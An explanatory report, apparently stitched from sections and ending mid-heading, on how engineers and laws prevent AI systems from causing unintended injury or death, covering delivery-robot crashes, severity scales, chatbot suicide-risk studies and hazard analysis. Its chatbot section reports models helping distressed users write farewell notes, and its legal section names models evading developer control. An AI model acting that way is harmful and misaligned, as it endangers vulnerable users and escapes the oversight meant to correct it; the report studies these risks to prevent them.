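# Protecting people from unintended harm by AI systems

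## What counts as unintended harm by an AI system?

Unintended harm by an AI system is injury or death that the system causes, or helps to cause, when nobody who built, deployed or used it meant to hurt the victim. AI systems now steer cars, carry groceries along pavements, move robot arms, recommend military targets and answer questions about medicine doses, so a software mistake can injure or kill someone. Much of the work of preventing such harm is older than AI. The field of system safety has studied accidents in partly automated machinery for decades, and its vocabulary is still useful. AI adds behaviour that a machine has learned from examples and that no engineer wrote down in advance.

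### Harm, hazard and risk

The standard safety definitions come from ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for the committees that write safety standards. A delivery robot can illustrate them. It is a small wheeled box that carries food or parcels along pavements and across roads, mostly without a human steering it. A hazard is a potential source of harm. The robot is a hazard when it is moving, and also when it is parked, because people can trip over it. A hazardous situation is a circumstance that exposes people to a hazard, such as a pedestrian walking beside the robot. A hazardous event is an event that can cause harm, such as the robot swerving while the pedestrian is beside it.

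ISO and IEC count damage to property and the environment as harm. From here on, this report uses "harm" only for injury to or death of a person, and calls damage to property "property damage". The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on AI systems that went wrong, has an entry on a robot from the company Coco that shattered the glass panels of a Chicago bus shelter in March 2026. Coco said that nobody was hurt. If so, the crash caused property damage but no harm, though anyone waiting for a bus would have been in a hazardous situation.

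Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity. ISO/IEC break the probability down into exposure to the hazard, the occurrence of a hazardous event, and the possibility of avoiding or limiting the harm once the event has begun. A designer can influence each part. Keeping the robot off crowded pavements reduces exposure, better steering makes swerves rarer, and a low speed gives people time to step aside. Making the robot lighter reduces the severity of the harm but not its probability.

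An incident in a parking garage at Arizona State University in September 2023 had all the elements of unintended harm by an AI system. The police report, *Starship Robot Vs Ped Incident* (Van Buhler, 2023), describes a parking employee on the ground with lower back pain. A Starship Technologies robot had run into her after "abruptly changing direction", according to the police file as quoted in 404 Media's *Delivery Robot Knocked Over Pedestrian, Company Offered ‘Promo Codes’ to Apologize*. Van Buhler, the police officer, marked the case as no crime.

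Unintended harm by an AI system includes injuries to people the system never touches. At about six in the evening on 26 October 2026, a Starship robot entered a crossing in Tallinn, Estonia, against a red light, and the driver of an approaching city bus braked hard. Standing passengers fell, and Daily Baltic's *Delivery robot collision injures up to nine bus passengers* (2026) reports that up to nine people were injured. An engineer who counted only the robot running into someone as a hazardous event would have missed all of these victims.

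ISO/IEC define safety as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable", and add that what people tolerate depends on the current values of society. A system that sometimes causes harm, such as a delivery robot that occasionally knocks someone over, can therefore still count as safe.

### Accidents and attacks

Engineers treat deliberate harm as a separate problem from unintended harm. Safety concerns what a system may do to the people and things around it when no attacker is involved, while security concerns what hostile people may do to the system. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) distinguishes the two by the direction of the harm. *此安全非彼安全* (Zhao, 2026), a paper on technical Chinese, does the same because Chinese engineers have long used one word, *anquan*, for both ideas.

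A robot that misreads a traffic light is a safety problem. If a stranger takes over its radio link and drives it at a crowd, that is a security problem, and the engineer has to consider who might attack, what they want and which weakness they would exploit. The choice between the two terms can also reflect an organisation's mission. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and, as Zhao recounts, put national security and criminal misuse at the centre of its work.

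Safety and security problems can cause each other. A cyberattack that disables a train's brakes is a security breach that can cause an accident and harm passengers. Equipment that engineers install for safety, such as a remote link for diagnosing faults, gives attackers another way in.

Misuse without malice is still a safety issue. ISO/IEC define reasonably foreseeable misuse as use that the supplier did not intend but that can result from readily predictable human behaviour, including the behaviour of children, elderly people and people with disabilities. A child who climbs onto a delivery robot for a ride is misusing it, but this is predictable, so the designer has to allow for it.

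### Six mechanisms of harm

Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, sorted real incidents by how the damage came about. The study appeared at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, and it distinguishes six mechanisms. Three involve intent:

- Harm by design, where the developer built the system for a harmful purpose.
- AI misuse, where a user turns a system to harmful ends against the developer's wishes.
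- Attacks on AI systems, where a cyberattack makes the system behave harmfully.

The other three are AI failures, failures of human oversight, and integration harm, which together make up unintended harm. Hoffmann places weapons under harm by design, since harm is their purpose, but notes that a system built for harm can also fail and do harm that nobody intended. Hoffmann's definition of harm includes lost income, lost visas and unfair treatment as well as injury and death. The examples below are meant to show how harm comes about.

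An AI failure is an error, a malfunction, a decline in performance or a biased output. For example, Arkansas used an algorithm to decide how many hours of home care people with disabilities would receive under a public health programme. Many recipients lost hours although their health had not changed. The algorithm mishandled conditions such as diabetes and cerebral palsy, and it miscalculated the allocation for more than 19% of the people in the programme. Neither the agency nor the vendor found the error until a lawsuit forced them to inspect the software.

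Human oversight fails when a person assigned to catch a machine's errors lets them through. A company that ran English tests for immigrants to the United Kingdom used voice recognition to find candidates who had sent someone else to sit the exam. Two staff members had to agree before a flagged result became invalid. Over three years the software flagged 97% of the recordings. That rate should have stopped the process, but the reviewers declared more than half of the flagged tests invalid, and the government cancelled visas and began deportations based on their list. Hoffmann suspects that the reviewers were influenced by automation bias, the tendency to treat a machine's output as more objective than it is.

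Integration harm is the least intuitive of the six, because the system may do what its makers intended and still cause harm by disrupting the work around it. Chicago's police adopted ShotSpotter, a network of microphones that detects gunfire. It led to about 70 dispatches a day, twice as many as before. Officers responding to those alerts reached emergency callers later and were less likely to arrest the offender.

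Delivery robots can hurt people in more than one of these ways. The robot in Tallinn misread a signal, which is an AI failure. The Chicago Tribune (2026) spoke to a man who needed stitches after he tripped over a robot while trying to catch a bus. That robot may have been working correctly, in which case the mistake was deploying it on a pavement where people run for buses.

### What incident reports can and cannot show

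The six mechanisms are patterns that recurred across incidents in the AI Incident Database. CSET's researchers first annotated more than 200 incidents, tracing in each a "chain of harm" from the system's deployment to the injury or loss, with a direct link between the system's behaviour and the outcome. Those incidents were not a random sample, so Hoffmann then tested the scheme on 200 chosen at random. AI failures were by far the most common mechanism, with 89 incidents, and some incidents involved several mechanisms.

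The sample does not show that AI failures cause a little under half of all harm by AI, because even a random sample of the database is not a random sample of what happens in the world. The database depends on journalists, who write about what is striking or already under debate. Hoffmann therefore expects dull mechanisms such as integration harm to be underrepresented. Harms that build up slowly, without a single event to report, hardly appear at all. The database also has no denominator, so it cannot be used to calculate rates. Calculating the accident rate of delivery robots, for example, requires a count of deliveries as well as accidents.

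An older study, *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021), found some malicious intent in 8 of the 92 incidents then in the database, under a tenth. In Hoffmann's sample of 200, 48 incidents were either harm by design or misuse, with too little information to tell which, and that number leaves out the clear cases of either. People may now use AI to do harm much more often, reporters may have become more interested when they do, or the two studies may have sorted their cases differently. The database cannot show which explanation is right.

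Intent is hard to judge from a news story. Some cases fall between pure accident and deliberate act, because the developer never considered the danger, or saw it and went ahead. Hoffmann counts these as unintentional unless there is evidence otherwise. That is a reasonable rule for sorting, but it means that the harms counted as "unintended" in these figures include many caused by carelessness.

Individual entries also need careful reading. Early accounts of a delivery robot crash in Tallinn reported that "up to nine" people were injured and that the robot left the scene. Within a week, the headline of Kaper (2026), *Delivery robot ran a red light, crashed and fled the scene*, reported nine injured and a robot that had fled. The Machine Record's *A Starship Technologies delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing* includes both the accusation and Starship's response that its data show the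 robot moving to a safe spot beside the road and standing there for several minutes. Automatic collection also introduces errors. The machine-written summary in OECD's *AI Delivery Robots Cause Injuries and Disruption in Los Angeles* (2026) lists a cyclist's head injury and broken collarbone, but according to the explanation printed beneath it, the source article describes no realized harm.

Incident reports are good evidence that a kind of accident can happen, and often of how. They are poor evidence of how often.

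### Why learned behaviour changes accident prevention

An engineer who writes a program to close a valve at a given pressure can state the rule and check the program against it. "Stop at a red light" is also easy to state. But a neural network learns from example images what counts as a red light, from every angle and in every kind of weather, and no document contains a complete specification to test it against. Williams and Yampolskiy point out that nobody has characterised such a system over its entire range of possible inputs.

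Even a complete specification would not be enough, because Khlaaf argues that safety has to address the harm a system can do while meeting its specification. In her example, the system requirement for an automated car is that it should get into the correct lane before a turn. The safety requirement is that it must not cross a lane boundary if that would force another road user, travelling at a legal speed, to accelerate, brake or corner at more than 2 metres per second squared. Someone has to think of the other road user to write the safety requirement, and the bus passengers in Tallinn needed the same kind of rule.

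Errors in learned systems also tend to cluster in rare situations, where there were few training examples. Adding random noise during training does not reliably expose them. Williams and Yampolskiy describe work by Uesato and colleagues, who deliberately searched for the disturbances that would most damage a learning agent's performance and found failures that would almost never have appeared by chance. Starship's explanation for the Tallinn incident fits this pattern. The company blamed a combination of night-time lighting, an illuminated advertisement and how the pedestrian and vehicle signals lined up from the robot's position. Its robots have made more than ten million deliveries, by the company's own count, which is good evidence about ordinary crossings but weak evidence about this one.

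Mechanical parts wear out more or less at random, so engineers can measure the average time between failures and fit a spare. Khlaaf explains that software errors are systematic, meaning that the same circumstances produce the same error and only a change to the design removes it. Identical robots are therefore prone to the same errors, and Starship responded to the accident by routing its robots away from the junction while it investigated. Spares also help less against systematic errors. After another delivery robot hit a Chicago bus shelter, its operator reported, according to the AI Incident Database, that all three of the robot's sensor systems had failed to detect the wall. It is more likely that all three were bad at detecting that wall than that they broke down independently at the same moment.

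Someone can die although no part has broken, because the system's perception or judgement was not good enough for the situation. Engineers call this a functional insufficiency. The Tallinn case may not be a pure example, because the Chinese news site Ifeng reported in *送货无人车闯红灯致9人受伤* (2026) that Starship's chief operating officer also mentioned a light sensor that had not worked properly. The Machine Record lists no finding by a regulator or court showing which account is right.

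### The layers of protection

Repairing individual parts of a system will not remove a danger that does not come from any single part. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence (2022)* argues that technical choices about the model alone cannot make an AI system safe, and that the analysis must include where the system is used, the people it affects and the institutions around it. In practice, that means several layers of protection. Safety researchers picture these layers as slices of Swiss cheese with holes in different places, and an accident happens when the holes line up. The holes also move over time. Williams and Yampolskiy describe how a good safety record makes staff complacent, so that they have drifted from the written procedure by the time they need it.

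The main layers, from the drawing board to the courtroom, are these:

1. Design removes a hazard or shrinks it, for instance by keeping a delivery robot light and slow.
2. Analysis is the search, before the public meets the system, for the ways in which it could hurt someone.
3. Runtime limits are monitors and guards, preferably much simpler than the AI they watch, that restrict or stop it during operation.
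4. Human oversight gives a person the task, and ideally the time and information, to notice an error and override it.
5. Permission to deploy lets an authority refuse, restrict or withdraw a system.
6. Incident reporting carries news of injuries and near misses back to the people who can change the design or the rules.
7. Liability decides who pays the injured person, and the prospect of paying gives companies a reason to take care over everything earlier in the list.

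ISO/IEC rank design above guards, and guards above instructions to the user, because protection built into a product is likely to keep working, whereas guards can fail and people may ignore instructions. Liability comes late, as in the Arizona parking attendant's lawsuit against Starship, which KYMA's *Arizona woman sues food delivery robot company for injuries* (2026) reported in July 2026, nearly three years after the fall.

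## How can one tell in advance whether a system could kill someone?

An engineer who wants to know whether a system could kill someone traces its outputs, whether movements, doses or sentences, to the point where they could injure a human body. Sometimes the route is short, as with a robot arm and the worker beside it. Sometimes it runs through a person's decision, as when a chatbot recommends a dose and the user swallows it. Four questions are enough for a first screening, and an outsider can often answer them from a product description:

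1. What does the system control? Look for energy (a moving mass, heat, electricity), a substance such as a drug, a weapon, or a decision on which somebody's life depends.
2. Who is within reach, including people who never chose to use the system?
3. How quickly could a person notice an error and intervene?
4. What happens when people use the system wrongly in ways that anyone could predict?

A system could kill someone if the answers about control, reach and misuse yield at least one believable sequence of events that ends in a death. This is true however much time there is to intervene, but the designer can use that time to decide whether to rely on a human to interrupt the sequence or to build in an automatic safeguard.

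| System | What it controls | Who is within reach | Time to intervene | Predictable misuse | Could it kill? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse robot | A heavy moving mass | Warehouse and maintenance workers | A second or less | A worker steps into its path to fetch a dropped box | Yes |
| Insulin-dosing program | A drug that is lethal in overdose | The patient | Moments before the injection, perhaps hours after it, none if the patient sleeps | The patient enters a meal twice | Yes |
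| General chatbot | Advice that people act on | Every user, including children and people in crisis | Depends on the user, who may be in no state to judge | Someone asks it for a dose, or confides a plan for suicide | Yes, through what the user does |
| Spam filter | Which messages arrive | The recipients | Often days | A clinic sends urgent test results by e-mail | Not in ordinary use |

Calculating kinetic energy helps with the physical cases. A robot that weighs 500 kilograms with its load and moves at 2 metres per second has a kinetic energy of ½ × 500 × 2² = 1,000 joules, about the same as a 50-kilogram sack that has fallen two metres. The robot could kill a worker by pinning them against a rack.

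A simple insulin program adds a dose for the meal to a dose that corrects the patient's blood sugar:

dose = carbohydrate ÷ carbohydrate ratio + (glucose − target) ÷ correction factor

Suppose a patient eats 60 grams of carbohydrate and needs one unit of insulin for every 10 grams. Their glucose is 180 milligrams per decilitre, the target is 100, and each unit lowers it by 40. The right dose is 6 + 2 = 8 units. If a faulty sensor reports 380 instead of 180, the program recommends 6 + 7 = 13 units. By the same arithmetic, the five extra units would push the patient's glucose 200 below the target, which is less than zero. Glucose cannot fall that far, but the patient could lose consciousness, have a seizure or die, even though the formula is correct and the program has followed it.

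The error can be as small as a missed decimal point. In 2023 the manufacturer Insulet warned users of its Omnipod 5 insulin pump that a phone app ignored a decimal point typed at the start of a dose, so ".5" became 5.

The spam filter is the most instructive of the four examples because whether it could kill someone depends on what it is used for. Blocking a newsletter won't kill anyone, but if a hospital starts sending potassium results through the same mail server, the filter could block a result that a patient's life depends on, even though its code hasn't changed.

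### Scales that ask about death

Safety engineers rate the severity of harm on formal scales. The US Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882E*, a standard for the safety of military systems, has four categories. "Catastrophic" covers possible death, permanent total disability, irreversible significant damage to the environment, and losses of at least $10 million. "Critical" includes permanent partial disability and injuries that could put three or more people in hospital. "Marginal" includes injuries that lead to at least one lost working day, and "negligible" includes those that lead to none. These definitions come from the 2012 text; GlobalSpec's *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023) lists an amended edition of September 2023 as current.

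One possible death is enough to put a hazard in the top severity category, "catastrophic", and a thousand possible deaths do not raise it higher. The engineer then combines severity with probability. A catastrophic hazard that is "improbable", generally less than one in a million, still counts as a medium risk. It stops counting as a risk only if a design change removes the hazard altogether. Training, warnings and protective equipment never count as removal.

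For software, the standard considers control instead of probability, because nobody can use historical data to estimate how often a single software function will fail, as engineers do for a pump or a valve. It grades software by how much authority it has over the hardware and whether anything independent could step in. Software that could cause a death gets an index of 1, the strictest grade, if it acts with no possibility of safe intervention, or if it acts alone but leaves time for an independent safety mechanism to intervene. Its developers must then analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code, and run in-depth safety tests. If a person or another system has to complete the command, and redundant safeguards cover each hazard, the index is 2 and code analysis is no longer required. If the software only influences an operator's decision, the index is 3.

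An automatic insulin pump would get a 1, and a program that only suggests doses could get a 2 if it had enough independent checks. A chatbot fits the scheme badly, because the standard was written with trained crews and known equipment in mind. The category for software that informs critical decisions applies only if there are redundant safeguards, and the category for software with mere influence applies only if the operator need not act to avoid an accident. A parent who asks a chatbot at night whether a feverish child needs an ambulance has no redundant safeguards and does need to act.

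ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, leaves the choice of scale to the manufacturer. Its companion guide, ISO/TR 24971, offers an example with five levels, which run from passing discomfort through treatable injury and permanent impairment to death. Death has a level of its own there, whereas the military scale groups it with the loss of expensive equipment. (The car industry's ASIL ratings also take account of whether a driver could still control the situation.)

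### Misuse that a designer should expect

Severity scales help only if the analyst has thought of the event that causes the harm, and many deaths begin when someone uses a product in a way its maker did not intend. Standards and laws differ in how they specify which misuse is reasonably foreseeable.

ISO 12100, the general standard for machine safety, lists the behaviour that a designer should expect. People lose concentration, act by reflex when something goes wrong, choose the easiest way to do a task, and feel pressure to keep a machine running in all circumstances. For example, a warehouse worker near the end of a shift might prop open a safety gate because every stop takes ten minutes. The designer cannot just blame the worker, because a gate that people have a strong reason to bypass is poorly designed.

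ISO 14971 covers predictable misuse of medical devices by professionals as well as lay users, including intentional misuse. A nurse might, for example, deliberately silence an alarm after its twentieth false warning. The manufacturer has to document this kind of misuse along with the intended use.

The EU AI Act's definition of reasonably foreseeable misuse covers misuse that results from human behaviour and, unlike the older standards, from interaction with other systems, including other AI systems. For example, a dosing program may be safe with the glucose sensor its makers tested but dangerous with an AI assistant that enters guesses about the patient's meals. Providers of systems the Act classes as high-risk have to assess the risks under both intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse. A general chatbot is not automatically high-risk under the Act, even though people predictably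 ask it medical questions regardless of its terms of service.

### Software that kills without touching anyone

Software that doesn't control a machine can still kill by giving bad advice, sending a patient to the wrong place, calculating a wrong dose, or failing to give a warning. Very Good Science's *Hazard*, a warning label for data projects, is meant for technology that could directly harm someone "even if used correctly". Its examples include driverless cars, chatbots that remind patients to take their medicine, and algorithms that recommend content about suicide to young people. The label comes with the question of whether anyone should build a system at all for a use in which no error is acceptable.

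A hospital alarm can endanger patients by failing to sound. Many American hospitals installed a prediction model from the software company Epic to give early warning of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection in which delay can be fatal. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) checked the model against 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. At the alert level it studied, the model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. It also raised alerts for 18% of all hospitalised patients, and only about one in eight of those had sepsis. The study did not establish that anyone died as a result, since clinicians had other ways to spot the illness. But a hospital that relied on the alarm would have been seriously exposed without its staff noticing, because they would see no alert whether a patient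 was healthy or the model had missed a case.

Testing the software alone can also make it seem safer than it is. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, Bean and colleagues (2025) gave 1,298 people in Britain medical scenarios written by doctors and asked what was wrong and where to seek help. Some used one of three chatbots, and a control group used whatever they normally would. The chatbots named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time when given the scenarios directly, but the people who consulted them did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than the control group. Users left out important details and did not always pick the right suggestion from the chatbot's answer.

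Those chatbots dated from 2024, and current ones are much more capable and may ask better questions. But the gap between 94.9% and 34.5% did not come from a lack of medical knowledge, so better medical exam scores are weak evidence that the gap has closed. To find out whether an advice system could kill someone, testers have to try it with the people who will use it.

### Chatbots and people at risk of suicide

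An AI system's output can lead to a death, most disturbingly when a chatbot talks with someone who is considering suicide. Developers have begun to publish how often such conversations happen. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) puts the number of weekly users at more than 900 million. If the share has stayed the same, that is about 1.35 million people every week. Given these figures, no chatbot developer can call these conversations an unforeseeable use.

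The estimate is rough because rare events are hard to count. OpenAI estimates that 0.05% of messages, or 50 in every 100,000, contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. Among 100,000 messages, a detector that caught 99% of these and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest would flag about 50 real cases and 1,000 false ones. This limits what a developer can do automatically, because calling an ambulance for every flagged message would send most ambulances to people who were in no danger.

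OpenAI tested its model on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. The updated GPT-5 complied with the company's rules for good responses in 91% of them, up from 77% for the version released that August. OpenAI estimated that responses falling short of those rules had become 65% less common in real traffic. The 9% failure rate in the test doesn't apply to the 1.35 million people, because OpenAI chose test conversations that were likely to provoke failures. The rules are also debatable, since when OpenAI asked clinicians to judge responses, any two of them agreed only 71% to 77% of the time.

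Anthropic's *Protecting well-being of users* describes similar work on its chatbot Claude, including a classifier that checks for signs of crisis and displays a banner with helplines. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6% of single requests that involved clear risk, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 98.7%. These scores do not show that Claude is safer than ChatGPT, because the two companies used different tests. They also cover only single requests with an obvious danger, which are easier to handle.

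Ambiguous requests are harder. HealthDay's *Chatbots do well responding to low and high risk suicide questions* reports that McBain and colleagues asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each of 30 questions 100 times. Clinicians had sorted the questions into five levels of risk. None of the chatbots directly answered a question at the highest level, and ChatGPT and Claude always answered those at the lowest. At the levels in between, how often the chatbots answered directly did not meaningfully follow the risk. Chatbots built for mental health care are not necessarily better. Scienceline's *Mental health chatbots struggle with suicide warning signs, study finds* (2026) describes a test of 29 chatbots, 24 of them intended for such care, in which the purpose-built ones fell short when a user sent suicidal messages.

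Long conversations are another weak point. OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* that its safeguards needed strengthening there, and that its classifiers sometimes underestimated how serious a message was. It later reported more than 95% reliability in a set of difficult long conversations.

The broadest independent evidence comes from Transluce, a nonprofit that studies the behaviour of AI models. It simulated more than 50,000 conversations between dozens of models and users with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania, using anonymised patterns from OpenAI and Anthropic to make the simulated users more realistic. Axios' *Study* (2026) reports that newer models were far less likely than older ones to encourage suicide explicitly, but most would still help with a farewell note or other practical preparations when the user's distress should have been apparent. Sometimes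 the same response also urged the user to seek support, so a test that only checks for a helpline number would pass it.

Improvement on tests is real progress, but none of these studies measured deaths. Simulated users cannot die, and developers rarely learn what happens to real users after they close the app. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* presents a newer safeguard that is meant to involve someone who could find out, by letting adults name a person close to them in advance. Several families have also sued chatbot companies, and the court cases may uncover facts that benchmarks cannot.

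### What counts as a "Killer AI"?

Summers and Coronado (2023), in *On Defining “Killer AI”*, call a system a Killer AI if it uses AI techniques and, "either by design or by circumstance", directly leads to physical harm or death. They regard the meaning of "directly" as obvious for a physical system such as a car. A virtual system such as a chatbot can only produce information, so they count "subsequent reactions", the separate human decisions that have to follow the output before anyone comes to harm. They hold the system directly responsible if the number of reactions *n* is less than a threshold *T*(*s*), which rises with the severity *s* of the potential harm.

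They rank severity in four steps: harm to one or a few people, harm to many, death of one or a few, and death of many. They place a single death above any number of injuries, arguing that injuries often heal. The military scale is more careful because it treats permanent total disability as equal to death.

Their main example is Molly Russell, a British girl who took her own life in 2017 after social media algorithms had flooded her feeds with romanticised images of self-harm. Summers and Coronado count one reaction, her own act. They do not count her distress, because she did not choose it. At the other extreme they consider a drug-discovery program that a researcher turned to finding poisons, and that produced 40,000 possible chemical weapons in six hours. Someone would have to make the chemical and then release it, which is two reactions, but the potential death toll is so large that the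 program still counts. (That case involves malice. It matters here only as a test of the definition.)

The definition is a useful corrective to the idea that only machines with moving parts can kill. It runs into trouble with harder cases, though:

- **A silent alarm.** If a sepsis model fails to flag a patient and nobody acts, the patient may die without any reaction at all. Zero is below any threshold, but the definition of a reaction assumes an output to which someone responds.
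- **The delivery robot in Tallinn.** The robot was a physical system, yet the bus passengers fell because a human driver braked. Harm from physical systems can run through other people's decisions too, and Summers and Coronado's count does not extend to them.
- **The poison program again.** They merge all the steps of making a chemical weapon into one reaction, on the ground that the steps can happen in any order. But a chemist has to obtain the ingredients before combining them, so their own rule would seem to split the reaction in two.
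- **A robot that bruises a shin.** Since physical harm is enough, this robot is a Killer AI as well.

Summers and Coronado do not put numbers on *T*. They would have a panel of developers, academics and legislators decide it case by case. That may be sensible for assigning responsibility after a death, but it makes the definition hard to use beforehand. For screening, it is enough to ask whether a believable chain of events could lead from the system to a death, and where someone could break that chain.

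### One death or fifty-one

Laws on the most advanced AI models cover deaths on a different scale. California's SB 53, whose enacted text is in the AGORA database of AI laws (*California SB 53*, 2025), requires large developers to publish how they manage "catastrophic risk". The law defines this as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will contribute materially to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion of property damage. It does not define "foreseeable" or "material".

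Besides the number, the test requires the model to have done one of three things: given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; without meaningful human oversight, carried out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evaded the control of its developer or user. Risks from information publicly available elsewhere in much the same form do not count. The law covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

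New York's RAISE Act originally had a higher threshold, which Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) gives as 100 or more deaths or $1 billion in damage. The amending bill, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), replaced this with California's wording, "more than fifty people". According to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the governor signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's comparison shortens the Californian threshold to "50+ deaths", which is wrong because the count starts at 51 and includes serious injuries as well as deaths.

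Under both laws, a chatbot that contributed to one suicide would not have realised a catastrophic risk. On a natural reading, the same is true of a chatbot that contributed to a thousand suicides, each in a separate conversation, because these are not a single incident and encouraging suicide is not among the listed acts. The military standard would put even one such death in its highest category.

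The two statutes do cover single deaths elsewhere. Developers must report any "critical safety incident", which includes loss of control of a model, or unauthorised access to its weights, that results in death or bodily injury. California allows 15 days for the report and New York 72 hours, and both require disclosure within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Neither law defines "loss of control", so it is unclear whether the term covers a chatbot that helps write a suicide note despite its training, or whether that is only a malfunction.

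Legislators set the threshold this high because they wanted to cover rare disasters at a few large companies without burdening everyone else, and because other laws already deal with dangerous products. But a company could fully comply with a law about catastrophic risk without telling the public anything about the most common way its systems could cause a death.

### Capability is not probability

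A screening test can establish that a system could kill someone, but not how often it will. An insulin pump that delivers one fatal overdose in a million patient-years gets the same "yes" as one that delivers a fatal overdose every week. A pump may also save many more lives than it takes, so a "yes" is a reason to investigate a system rather than ban it.

The probability that a new AI system will kill someone is hard to estimate. The system has no failure history, and its makers may change the software every few weeks, so last year's record is for a different product. Even if it completes 1,000 trials without a failure, and the trials are independent and resemble real use, it could still fail as often as about once in 333 uses, at the usual 95% confidence level. A million people will also use it in situations that no trial resembled.

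General-purpose models pose a further difficulty, because nobody can answer the questions about reach and time to intervene until the model is put to a particular use. The same model can write a birthday poem and draft a prescription. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) use a common definition of safety-critical systems, as those whose failure could cause death or major damage to property or the environment, and conclude that the most advanced models meet it in some deployment contexts. They also criticise developers who argue that a model is safe to release because tests have found nothing wrong with it. They point out that an aircraft engine is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, and that test flights without a crash are only part of the evidence.

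The developer of a general model can screen predictable uses, such as medical advice and conversations about suicide. A company that connects the model to a pump, a forklift or an emergency hotline knows far more about who could be harmed and how fast they could react. It has to repeat the test for its own product, and again whenever the product, its users or the surrounding equipment changes.

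## How is a hazard analysis done when part of the system has learned its behaviour?

Engineers carry out a hazard analysis while they can still change the design. In older machinery, they mostly looked for parts that might break. Learned components can also be unsafe when nothing has broken, as when a pedestrian detector misses someone. Because of these functional insufficiencies, engineers have added methods that do not start from a fault.

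One example is the prototype driverless delivery depot that Pandey, Stevens and Liu (2026) describe in *Functional Safety Analysis for Infrastructure-Enabled Depot Autonomy System*. The system moves vans between drop-off lanes, washing bays, chargers and loading docks. Cameras and laser scanners cover the depot floor. A central computer uses them to predict where people and vehicles will go, and sends each van a path ten times a second. Each van also has its own short-range radar and camera, and brakes automatically when they detect an obstacle. A human operator watches a dashboard, and workers can press emergency-stop buttons. The vans' top speed is 15 miles per hour.

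### From a function to a safety goal

The car industry usually uses hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA), a method from ISO 26262, the international standard on faults in vehicle electronics. Pandey and colleagues followed a version of HARA from *Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment for an Automated Unmanned Protective Vehicle* (Stolte, Bagschik and colleagues, 2017), which analyses a driverless vehicle that protects roadworks on motorway hard shoulders.

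The analysts begin by listing what the system is supposed to do, such as braking or sending a path. They then combine each function with guide words, standard prompts for the ways a function can go wrong. The depot study used "loss of function", "more than intended", "less than intended" and "intermittent". For example, "acceleration" combined with "more than intended" describes a van that speeds up on its own, and "sending a path" combined with "intermittent" describes a van that follows an outdated path.

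This search produced eight hazards, all of which end in a collision with a pedestrian. The van can lose its obstacle detection, its brakes or its link to the computer. It can also accelerate unintentionally or receive its path updates late. The depot's sensors can stop detecting objects, the computer can predict movements wrongly, and the emergency stop can be unavailable.

The analysts pair each malfunction with an operating situation, because brakes that fail in an empty yard hurt nobody. Each pair is a hazardous event, which they rate on three scales. Severity runs from S0, no injuries, to S3, life-threatening or fatal injuries. Exposure, from E0 to E4, measures how often the vehicle is in that situation. Controllability, from C0 to C3, measures how likely the driver or the person in danger is to prevent the harm. Becker, Nasser and Brewer (2020), in *Hazard and Safety Analysis of Automated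 Transit Bus Applications*, explain that C2 means 90% to 99% of drivers could avert the harm, and C3 means fewer than 90% could.

A table in ISO 26262 converts the ratings into an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), which sets how rigorously engineers must develop the function. If none of the ratings is zero, the table gives the same result as adding them up. A total of 10 is ASIL D, the strictest level; 9 is C, 8 is B and 7 is A. Anything lower is QM (quality management), meaning the company's ordinary quality procedures are enough.

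Changing one rating can raise the ASIL by two levels. *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a car that is slowing down at 40 kilometres per hour when its motor unexpectedly pushes it forward, with a pedestrian crossing 33 metres ahead. Experts rated the event E4, S3 and C1, choosing C1 because the driver still had room to react. Those ratings add up to 8, which is ASIL B. A language model gave C3 instead of C1, which raised the total to 10, or ASIL D.

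The last step is to write a safety goal that would prevent the hazardous event. The depot study has six goals, each graded for three situations. "Slow" means below 10 miles per hour and "fast" means 10 to 25, which leaves a margin above the depot's speed limit. "Fenced" means that people cannot walk freely where the vans drive.

| Safety goal | Slow, fenced | Fast, fenced | Fast, open |
|---|---|---|---|
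| The van detects obstacles itself and avoids them | QM | QM | B |
| The brakes stop the van despite any single fault | QM | QM | B |
| Speed and acceleration stay within set limits | A | A | C |
| The link to the van is robust and monitored | QM | QM | A |
| The depot's sensors detect obstacles in the van's path | QM | A | C |
| An emergency stop is always available | QM | A | C |

The grade of the goal for the depot's sensors depends on the situation, even when the sensors are identical. For slow vans behind a fence, the grade is QM. Faster vans need more than 10 metres to stop and can kill someone at 25 miles per hour, so the grade rises to A. Without the fence, people are in the vans' path far more often, so the grade rises to C.

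A depot owner can therefore either develop the sensors to a strict standard or install a fence and a speed limiter. Pandey and colleagues recommend starting with slow vans in a fenced area. Safety then depends on the limiter working, which is presumably why its goal is never graded below A. Some owners will want slow vans to drive where workers walk freely, but Pandey and colleagues do not grade that combination.

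### Unsafe commands instead of broken parts

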